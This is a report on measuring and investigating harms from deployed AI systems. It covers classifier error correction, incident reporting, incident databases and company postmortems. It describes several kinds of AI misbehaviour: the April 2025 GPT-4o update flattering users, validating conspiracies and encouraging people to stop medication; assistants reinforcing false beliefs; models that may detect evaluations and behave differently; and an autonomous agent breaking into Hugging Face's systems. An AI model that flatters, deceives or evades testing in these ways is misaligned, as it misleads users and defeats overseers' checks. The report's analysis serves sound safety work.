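| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

The rates vary greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. An overall average would therefore fall if programmers used the assistant more, even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

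The ratings are less precise than the percentages suggest. The larger model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that figure includes "moderate" conversations that it rated "severe". The first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered. In some conversations flagged for users treating Claude as a master, the users had instead made Claude call them master.

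The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. If a user came back a week later and said that the advice had ruined a friendship, the researchers could not connect the two conversations.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or judgement, often expressing regret. A developer that measured benefit by ratings would therefore count some of the worst conversations as successes.

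In the same set, the share of conversations with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. One possibility is that as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations would make up more of the set.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The table shows its figures, and the last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that the company's chief executive reported that month.

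| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

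They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already ill. To estimate its effect, a researcher would need to know how similar people fared without it.

OpenAI also reported that an update to its model had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%. Outside clinicians compared responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from an older model, GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Both results describe what ChatGPT wrote and don't show whether more people called a helpline or survived.

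Outsiders can do little to check such figures. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators have to take companies' reports on chatbot use at face value. An auditor would need the definitions, a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, and the detection system's error rates. OpenAI's announcement does not give the error rates.

In a later update, OpenAI described work on risks that become clear only over time, because the signs can be spread across many messages or mixed into ordinary conversation. A system that judges each message separately would miss these cases. The work so far covers self-harm and harm to others.

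### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

All these estimates depend on a *classifier*, software that sorts conversations into categories. As with the sepsis alerts, most flags can be wrong when the harm is rare. OpenAI compares its system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 99.5% of harmless ones (its specificity). It flags 0.6% of all conversations. Some of those flags are correct and the rest are false positives:

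flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (0.006 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001 ÷ 0.895 ≈ 0.11%

In a million conversations, about 1,117 are harmful. The classifier catches 1,005 of them and misses 112. It also flags about 4,995 harmless conversations, so five out of six flags are wrong. A developer that published the flag rate as the rate of harm would overstate it more than fivefold.

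The correction is only as good as the error rates in it, and the specificity matters most.

| Harmless conversations cleared | Estimated true rate, if 0.6% are flagged |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 0.11% |
| 99.6% | 0.22% |
| 99.9% | 0.56% |

By contrast, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

The developer therefore has to measure these error rates on real traffic. The classifier might clear 99.9% of harmless conversations in a test set of recipes and holiday plans, but it will wrongly flag a larger share in real use, where novelists describe murders and nurses ask about overdoses. A test set of deliberately hard cases overstates the error rates. OpenAI says error rates on its own difficult test conversations do not represent normal use.

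Measuring a specificity of 99.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to label about 19,000 harmless conversations. Starting with the flagged conversations takes less labelling. If a classifier flags about 6,000 conversations per million, and reviewers read a random 600 of those and find 100 harmful ones, then about a sixth of its flags are correct and it is catching about 1,000 harmful conversations per million.

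The developer still has to look for harms the classifier missed. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm. By the 3 ÷ n rule, up to 0.1% of unflagged conversations could still be harmful, or another 1,000 per million. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.2%. Reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold would help narrow this range, provided the analysis accounts for the uneven sampling.

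This requires people to read private conversations, which Clio was designed to avoid. A developer could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Such a check could change the published figures a great deal. If OpenAI's 0.15% is an uncorrected share of flagged users, and its system wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unaffected users, about two thirds of those flagged are false positives. If the system instead flags no one wrongly but misses half of the real cases, the true share is 0.3%.

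Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because many users never come back to say what happened. That is reasonable only if there are few false positives. They report 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for users to act against their values. If the classifier wrongly flagged actual harm in about 2% of these, that would account for all of the roughly 270 cases in the sample. Their confidence interval, 0.016% to 0.021%, covers sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes.

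### Finding out what happened next

Finding out what happened after a conversation usually requires asking the user. A month later, a developer could ask a random sample of users what they did, how it turned out and whether they would want the same advice again. The sample should include users whose conversations no classifier flagged, since those conversations may contain harms that nobody has defined yet.

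Asking users is a better way to find regret than to find false beliefs. In Anthropic's study, most users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still held them, and some thanked Claude. They would appear satisfied in a survey unless it also included questions about consequences such as lost money, broken friendships or missed medical treatment.

Surveys also can't separate cause from effect, because lonely people may already talk to an assistant more. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT therefore studied emotional use of ChatGPT by combining log analysis with a randomised trial of how using it affects emotional wellbeing. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from that year, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and report that neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. The title of the second states that people "readily follow personal advice from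 AI". Logs could not have shown whether people followed the advice or benefited from it, because they record only the conversation.

Trials are better suited to common effects, such as a slight change in loneliness, than to rare crises. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a trial with 1,000 participants would include one or two people a week with signs of suicidal planning. Logs cover enough people for a developer to find the rare cases, but they can't show what caused them, so the developer needs both trials and logs.

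### Testing the assistant that people use

Outsiders cannot see the logs, but they can ask an assistant questions and check the answers. Most do this through the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of questions. But the public uses a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and memory of earlier conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's website and the API respond differently to users with delusions. They ran 14 scenarios through both, using GPT-4o and GPT-5. A language model played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand and graded the replies over 20 turns. OpenAI had withdrawn one update of GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering users. With GPT-4o, the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website, and the website referred users to outside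 help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the website did worse than the API, but the gap was smaller.

The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 scenarios and agreement between the graders was moderate. But an evaluator could not correct API results with a fixed adjustment, because the gap changed direction between models. The behaviour of one API version also reversed between two tests two months apart.

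In a larger comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to the websites and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other, five times each. Answers through the API were more consistent and, on average, 3.4 percentage points more accurate. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between two successive versions of the model. Adding leaked copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests did not reliably close the gap.

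The companies don't disclose exactly which model answers on their websites, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues also turned off memory, and web search where they could, so their website results still differ from what most people see.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using common questions from Google's search suggestions. In October, a month before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of outdated or wrong answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

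The announcement does not state whether the researchers used the public websites or the APIs, so readers can't tell how closely the answers match what voters saw. Meta raised this objection to an earlier election test in 2024, when a spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not match what people normally experience with a chatbot, PBS reported.

The objection is plausible, since a safeguard that directs voters to current information could prevent many outdated answers. But a company can't assume its website does better. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the websites did slightly worse on average, though without web search, which matters most for election dates. A direct comparison would take little effort. By the standard sample-size formula, about 180 independent answers from each version would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 33% from one of 20%.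 API results also matter because other companies build products on the API, and their customers may never get the website's safeguards.

Other groups found similar problems before the midterms. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Missouri Senate race. Some errors came from websites that had apparently used AI to write their information.

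These tests can find harms that log analysis misses. Before the 2024 election, Anthropic used Clio to look for risks in conversations about US politics. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was prohibited campaigning, such as writing campaign material. But a conversation in which Claude gave a voter the wrong deadline would have looked like ordinary civic education.

Outside tests can miss harms too. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect an evaluation and may behave differently during one. Testers also have to guess what people ask, and they see only the model's answer.

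Estimating the harm to voters would therefore take evidence from several sources. Suppose 200,000 people asked an assistant how to vote, and 5.9% of them, or 11,800 people, got answers that could mislead. If one in ten of those people relied on the answer without checking it, about 1,200 people were at risk of losing their vote. Outsiders can estimate the share of misleading answers, but only the developer has the logs of how many people asked, and someone would have to survey the voters to find out how many relied on the answers without checking them.

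## Collecting complaints and incident reports

People affected by an AI system can report harms that surveys and tests miss, since those mostly find harms that somebody has thought to look for. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not noticed this before release, but users posted so many examples online that the company withdrew the update about a week later, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

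That fault was unusually easy to publicise because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe delusions that developed over weeks of talking to ChatGPT, but Dai and colleagues found no comparably decisive response to these reports. People need a dedicated channel for reporting harms that affect few people or embarrass those affected.

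### A channel that people will use

People can complain about an AI system only if they know it was involved. The city's letter tells applicants that a scoring tool selected them, but patients may not know that AI software wrote their appointment notes unless the clinic tells them.

People also have to be able to find the channel for complaints. An AI assistant can have a report button beside each answer, while a benefits office needs to print a phone number on its letters and leave forms at advice charities. Relatives should be able to report problems too, because a person with a delusion may see nothing wrong. Staff can test the channel by using it. The New York State Comptroller made test calls about hiring tools, and most never reached the right department.

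The form should let people describe what happened in their own words and language, without requiring proof that AI was at fault. A statement such as "I sent every document and you still stopped my rent money" is enough to start with.

Finally, people must be safe from reprisal. Someone who depends on a caseworker's goodwill may not risk complaining about that office. The city can keep complaints away from the staff who decide the person's benefits, and let a charity file for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporting. Confidential reporting is usually the best default because the staff who receive the report can ask questions and find the case in the log, but no one else sees the person's name. Some people will report only anonymously, so the channel should allow that too.

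A single reporting channel rarely reaches everyone. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that US aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

Who runs the channel also matters. A developer has the technical records and can fix the fault, but can ignore the complaints. An outside charity can pressure the developer but may know only what people tell it. A deployer is often a good compromise. For example, Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' reports about an AI tool for writing medical notes. The hospital system can warn its staff and press the vendor for changes.

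### What a useful report contains

A report needs enough detail for staff to find the case and judge the harm. The examples below are for the city's benefits tool.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case number, or date and place | Application 20417 | Finding the score, threshold and model version in the log |
| What the system did | Held my housing benefit | Identifying the output |
| What happened next | €600 of rent arrears and a warning from the landlord | Judging the outcome and its severity |
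| Dates | Held on 3 March, noticed on 20 March | Measuring the detection lag |
| Whether it is still happening | Yes | Deciding which cases are urgent |
| Who was affected, and who is reporting | My mother; I am her daughter | Avoiding duplicates and contacting the right person |
| Group details (optional) | Aged 58, disabled | Comparing groups |
| Evidence | The letter and a bank statement | Checking the account |
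| For a near miss, what prevented the harm | A caseworker noticed a misplaced decimal point | Learning which safeguard worked |
| Contact details and permissions | Phone after 5 p.m.; do not share my name | Following up safely |

People reporting a problem shouldn't have to know the model version, because staff can look it up. For an AI assistant, the form should accept whole conversations and descriptions of several weeks of use, because each message may look harmless on its own.

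### Why pilots report near misses

No one is harmed by a near miss, so no one complains. If a caseworker notices that the tool has misread someone's savings and releases the payment, they may be the only person who knows. Reporting the mistake could prevent the next one, but it takes time and may annoy a manager.

American aviation faced this problem after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

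The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and other staff report safety incidents confidentially. The reports go to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a reason to report, and regular bulletins show them that somebody reads the reports.

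The city could copy most of this. Caseworkers could report near misses to the audit office, which would remove their names and publish what changed as a result. Managers would have to promise not to use the reports in performance reviews. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, according to Wei and Heim.

The FAA's promise works because the agency controls the penalty that pilots fear. AI companies mainly fear lawsuits. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that they are reluctant to document harms because opponents in court could obtain the records. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found that AI developers, the organisations using their systems and government bodies rarely report incidents.

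McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make one company's product safer, but it would leave competitors unaware of the danger, as TWA's pilots were, and could make it harder for victims to prove their case. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a penalty discourages voluntary reports. It is better to separate the two, with a confidential channel for staff and a complaints process that can award compensation.

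### Why counts of reports are not rates

The number of reports depends on how many people used the system, how often it harmed them and how many of those harmed came forward:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harmed people who report

In this invented example, a newspaper writes about a benefits system between the two periods, and more people learn that they can complain.

| | Before the article | After the article |
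|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm rate | 2% | 1% |
| People harmed | 200 | 200 |
| Share who report | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |
| Reports per 1,000 decisions | 2 | 2 |

Reports doubled while the harm rate halved. Dividing reports by the number of decisions helps, but it still hides the improvement because people became more willing to report. Reports may also fall while the system gets worse if applicants conclude that nobody reads their complaints.

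To interpret the number of complaints, the agency needs to estimate what share of wrongly treated people complain. It could find 50 such people through random checks and ask whether they had complained. If five had, the estimated share would be 10%, and 40 justified complaints would suggest that about 400 people had been wrongly treated. But the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 3% to 22%, and the real number could be from about 180 to 1,200. The agency would also have to check how many complaints were justified.

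### Unusual pairs in drug safety

An organisation that answers complaints one at a time can miss what they have in common. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. But Dai and colleagues point out that researchers who analysed the complaints together found troubling patterns.

Drug regulators look for patterns without knowing how many people took a drug. They check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug, using the *proportional reporting ratio*:

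PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and b is the number of other reports about the drug. For all other drugs, c is the number of reports of the same reaction and d is the number of reports of anything else. Under a rule of thumb that Evans, Waller and Davis published in 2001, a drug and reaction deserve a closer look when at least three reports link them, the ratio is at least 2 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

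The same calculation works for AI products. Suppose hospitals send in 400 reports about one AI note-taking tool, and 60 of them (15%) concern medicines that patients must take on a schedule. For competing tools, 100 of 2,000 reports (5%) do. The ratio is 3, so someone should read those 60 reports.

Publicity that increases every kind of complaint equally does not change the ratio, although a news story about medication errors would. An unusual pair is a reason to investigate, but the ratio does not measure risk. A tool that makes three times as many errors of every kind as other tools has a ratio of 1. If the developer then fixes most of the other faults and other reports fall from 340 to 140, the ratio rises to 6 even though medication errors are no more common.

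### Testing whether one group is over-represented

Reports can also show that a system harms one group more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who could have reported. The test asks whether the first share is more than β times the second:

group's share of reports > β × group's share of the population

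The method assumes that the organisation knows the make-up of the population, such as everyone who applied for a benefit. In its basic form, it also assumes that reports arrive independently and that their mix does not change over time, although Dai and colleagues say they can relax this. Turning over-representation into evidence of harm takes a further assumption about who reports. If the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, then:

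group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate ≥ β ÷ b

For example, suppose disabled applicants make up more than 1.5 times their expected share of complaints. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average applicant, the tool harms them at least 1.2 times as often as average. But if a charity helps them complain, and they therefore file 1.5 times as many complaints per harm, their larger share may be due entirely to higher reporting.

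The test runs as reports arrive, and one version works like the betting test for error rates. Each group starts with an imaginary £1, and every report changes the amount:

M(t) = M(t−1) × [1 + λ × (x(t) − β × q)]

Here x(t) is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, q is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The method adjusts λ as it goes, but this example fixes it at 0.5 for simplicity. If disabled people are 10% of applicants and β is 1.5, a complaint from a disabled applicant multiplies the money by 1.425 and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.925.

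The alarm level is the number of groups divided by the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm. With ten groups and an accepted chance of 5%, it is £200. If disabled applicants file 30% of the complaints, the money for their group will typically reach that level after about 100 complaints.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine reactions. The researchers replayed them in order and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with β set at 2 and a 10% limit on false alarms. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The studies that identified young men as the worst affected group were published later.

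The replay benefited from hindsight, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. Watching 100 reactions instead of one would raise the alarm level from £290 to £29,000. Because the money grows by multiplication, reaching the higher level would take roughly 80% more reports of the same reaction, so the alarm would still have been useful.

They also tested the method on real mortgage records from 2019, but with simulated complaints. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain. The groups it flagged suffered the harm 1.70 times as often as average. When financially healthy applicants were the least likely to complain, the first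 alarm came after an average of 403 reports, and the flagged groups suffered the harm 1.65 times as often as average.

Requiring stronger over-representation made the test much slower. When β was 1.8, it needed 16,425 reports on average in the first case. A faster test, whose limit on false alarms is only approximate, sometimes did badly. In one setting, the groups it flagged suffered the harm only 1.05 times as often as average.

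The method is promising for systems with many complaints and good records of who uses them. But a group that suffers twice the average harm and reports it half as often will file its expected share of complaints, so the test will not flag it. The organisation still needs random checks to find such groups.

### Three public databases

Public databases collect cases from many organisations. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began building in 2018. Human editors review the submissions and also search for cases themselves. By mid-November 2026, the database's case numbers had reached 1,828.

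The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find cases in the news. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 in mid-November 2026. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into *incidents*, in which AI led to harm; *hazards*, in which it plausibly could; and events that are neither. Other models add details such as the type of harm and who was affected.

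According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT tracker classifies 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own. Language models sort the cases by cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act, and rate the severity of 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale.

None of these totals measures how many people AI has harmed. One entry in the AI Incident Database is about a Taiwanese scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people using voice-changing software, and another is about a driverless bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and injured nobody. The OECD total includes a US Federal Reserve survey about financial risks, which the monitor lists as a hazard. The monitor also classes a Microsoft outage as an AI incident because the Copilot assistant was among the services that failed, although its own explanation includes the company's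 denial that AI was the cause.

The databases also depend on what journalists cover and what editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 cases between May and July 2026. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had searched the country's media for older cases. Atherton warns that such clusters do not show how often harm occurs in a country or at a company. Our World in Data notes that the database probably undercounts incidents in regions with less media coverage. The type of harm matters too, since a fake video of a politician is much more likely to make the news than a housing benefit stopped by mistake.

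Diffuse harms are even harder to record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the severity scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. An older version of the *AI Incident Tracker* showed at most three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year. The counts are probably low because gradual changes are hard to report as events, rather than because such harms are rare.

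Trends in the databases are easy to misread. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database's count had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. AI use also grew very rapidly over this period, so harm per use could have risen or fallen. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to AI's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation grew. But a category's share can fall while its count rises. For example, if capability and robustness failures rose from 40 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 300, their share would halve.

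MIT advises treating these patterns as indicative and checking them by other means, because reporting is voluntary and the sample is biased. MIT also says on the tracker's website that its software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a low standard for severity. When two experts rated ten incidents in the pilot study described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' consensus less than chance would predict. Better instructions brought the best model up to the human standard, but the team had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents.

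The databases are more useful as collections of examples. A city considering buying a benefits tool can look up how similar tools have failed and add checks for those failures to its monitoring plan.

### Systems that no developer watches

Many reporting schemes are designed on the assumption that developers can see how people use their models. Developers usually can't see this for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which open models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The paper also notes that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business.

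New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covers models based on how much money and computing power were used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this misses much of the risk from agents, which also depends on how independently they act, where people deploy them and which tools they can use. For example, a model that is cheap to train but can make bank transfers may do more damage than an expensive one that only answers questions.

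Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain. For an agent that makes payments, this could include the company hosting the model, the maker of the payment software, the business using the agent and the bank that notices a strange transfer. Each may see only part of the incident, so their reports need common fields that identify the model, the agent's software and the time. Matias and Zhang also call for shared standards, cheaper ways to report and rules on conflicts of interest, since the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

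A case from July 2026 shows why victims also need a way to report incidents. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI could identify the agents because it was running them in an internal test. If someone had instead been running an open model on a private computer, the victim's report might have been the only one.

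## Investigating incidents and correcting the cause

Once a complaint, audit or alarm has revealed a harm, someone has to find out what went wrong, who else it affected and whether the repair works. Suppose the developer of the city's benefits tool releases an update on 2 March. From then on, the tool sometimes misses the decimal point when it reads a scanned bank statement. It reads savings of €412.50 as €41,250, and the city withholds the applicant's money. A caseworker notices the error on 20 March.

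### Seven steps

1. *Limit the harm.* The head of benefits switches the tool off, and the city pays everyone whose money it held because of savings read from a scan. Stopping everything is not always right. Japan AISI, a government safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend much more than they need to.
2. *Preserve the records.* Before anyone repairs the tool, staff copy the model version, settings, scans, logs and emails about the update, and suspend routine deletion. They keep the copies where neither the developer nor the system can alter them.
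3. *Rebuild the sequence.* Staff write a timeline, with the evidence for each entry and what each person knew at the time. They then run the same applications through the old and new versions. If only the new one misreads the scans, the update is very probably the cause. An AI assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so its investigators have to repeat each test.
4. *Ask why each safeguard missed it.* For each one, staff ask whether it ran, whether it gave a warning and whether anyone acted on the warning. The developer may have tested only typed amounts. The month's holds may have reached 125, just under the alarm level of 130. "The caseworker should have been more careful" is not enough of an answer, because the next caseworker will be just as busy.
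5. *Find everyone affected.* Perhaps six people complained, but the log shows 60 holds based on a misread scan. Staff also check a random sample of other applications, in case the fault took a form they did not search for.
6. *Fix and compensate.* The developer corrects the reading of scans, and the city has a caseworker confirm any amount that would trigger a hold. All 60 people get the arrears and compensation promised in the monitoring plan.
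7. *Check that the fix worked in use.* Suppose the fault affected 5% of scans. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 60 clean scans in a row are good evidence of an improvement, but showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300.

These steps resemble ordinary practice in computer security. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies for developers of advanced AI agents, likewise has developers collect evidence, stop the unwanted activity and strengthen their containment before the agents resume. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.)

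### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering passed review. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

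| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good | None of the tests required for launch tracked flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and people can prefer an agreeable answer |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named flattery, and OpenAI gave the numbers more weight |

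The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had just taught the model to earn. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar weakness in ratings of Claude. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its required tests measured it.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good figures and a few testers' unease. It launched the update, and now calls that the wrong decision.

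The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which is fast.

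OpenAI's explanation also changed. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not disclose until the second account, a few days later, that testers had had doubts and that it had launched anyway. This was the most useful fact for preventing a repeat, because it showed that the review had produced a warning.

Neither account mentions any attempt to find people who had acted on the model's encouragement, for example by stopping their medication. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100,000 of them did something harmful because of that encouragement, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI handled the first step of an investigation quickly and the fourth candidly, but apparently left out the fifth.

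It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to:

- add tests for flattery to its release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI kept these promises. The figures it published in October 2025 show that it was by then measuring emotional attachment to ChatGPT and responses to users in crisis. That is progress, but it doesn't show that a bad result would stop a release. Outsiders can check whether update notes list limitations, but they can't see when OpenAI cancels a launch or when managers overrule a tester. The company could publish a yearly count of both.

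### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to faults in the computer systems that run the models, not to their training.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model | 4 September |
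| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| Hidden fault in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips | About 25 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Around 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

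A hypothetical example shows why early complaints looked like the usual grumbling. Suppose users are unhappy with 5% of normal answers and 50% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the share of answers that users are unhappy with rises only from 5% to 5.4%. If 16% do, it rises to 12.2%.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed, especially those that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. An organisation can make such connections easier to spot by marking every system change on the same chart as complaints.

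A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the third, deeper fault. They exposed it in August 2025 when they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a system after a fix, even when engineers are confident that they understand the problem.

OpenAI overruled a warning before launch, so it mainly needed to change what could block a release. Anthropic needed better measurements of the live service because it had no clear warning until users complained. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the systems that customers use, and tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy.

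A company can also declare an incident resolved before every customer has the fix. Anthropic declared this one resolved on 17 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. But in the postmortem linked from that notice, it wrote that one fix was still being rolled out to customers who used Claude through Amazon.

### When models under test affected outsiders

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had affected real outside systems during training or testing. These incidents show how long a harm can go unnoticed and how much an investigation depends on the company's cooperation, though they are not evidence of how released products serve their users.

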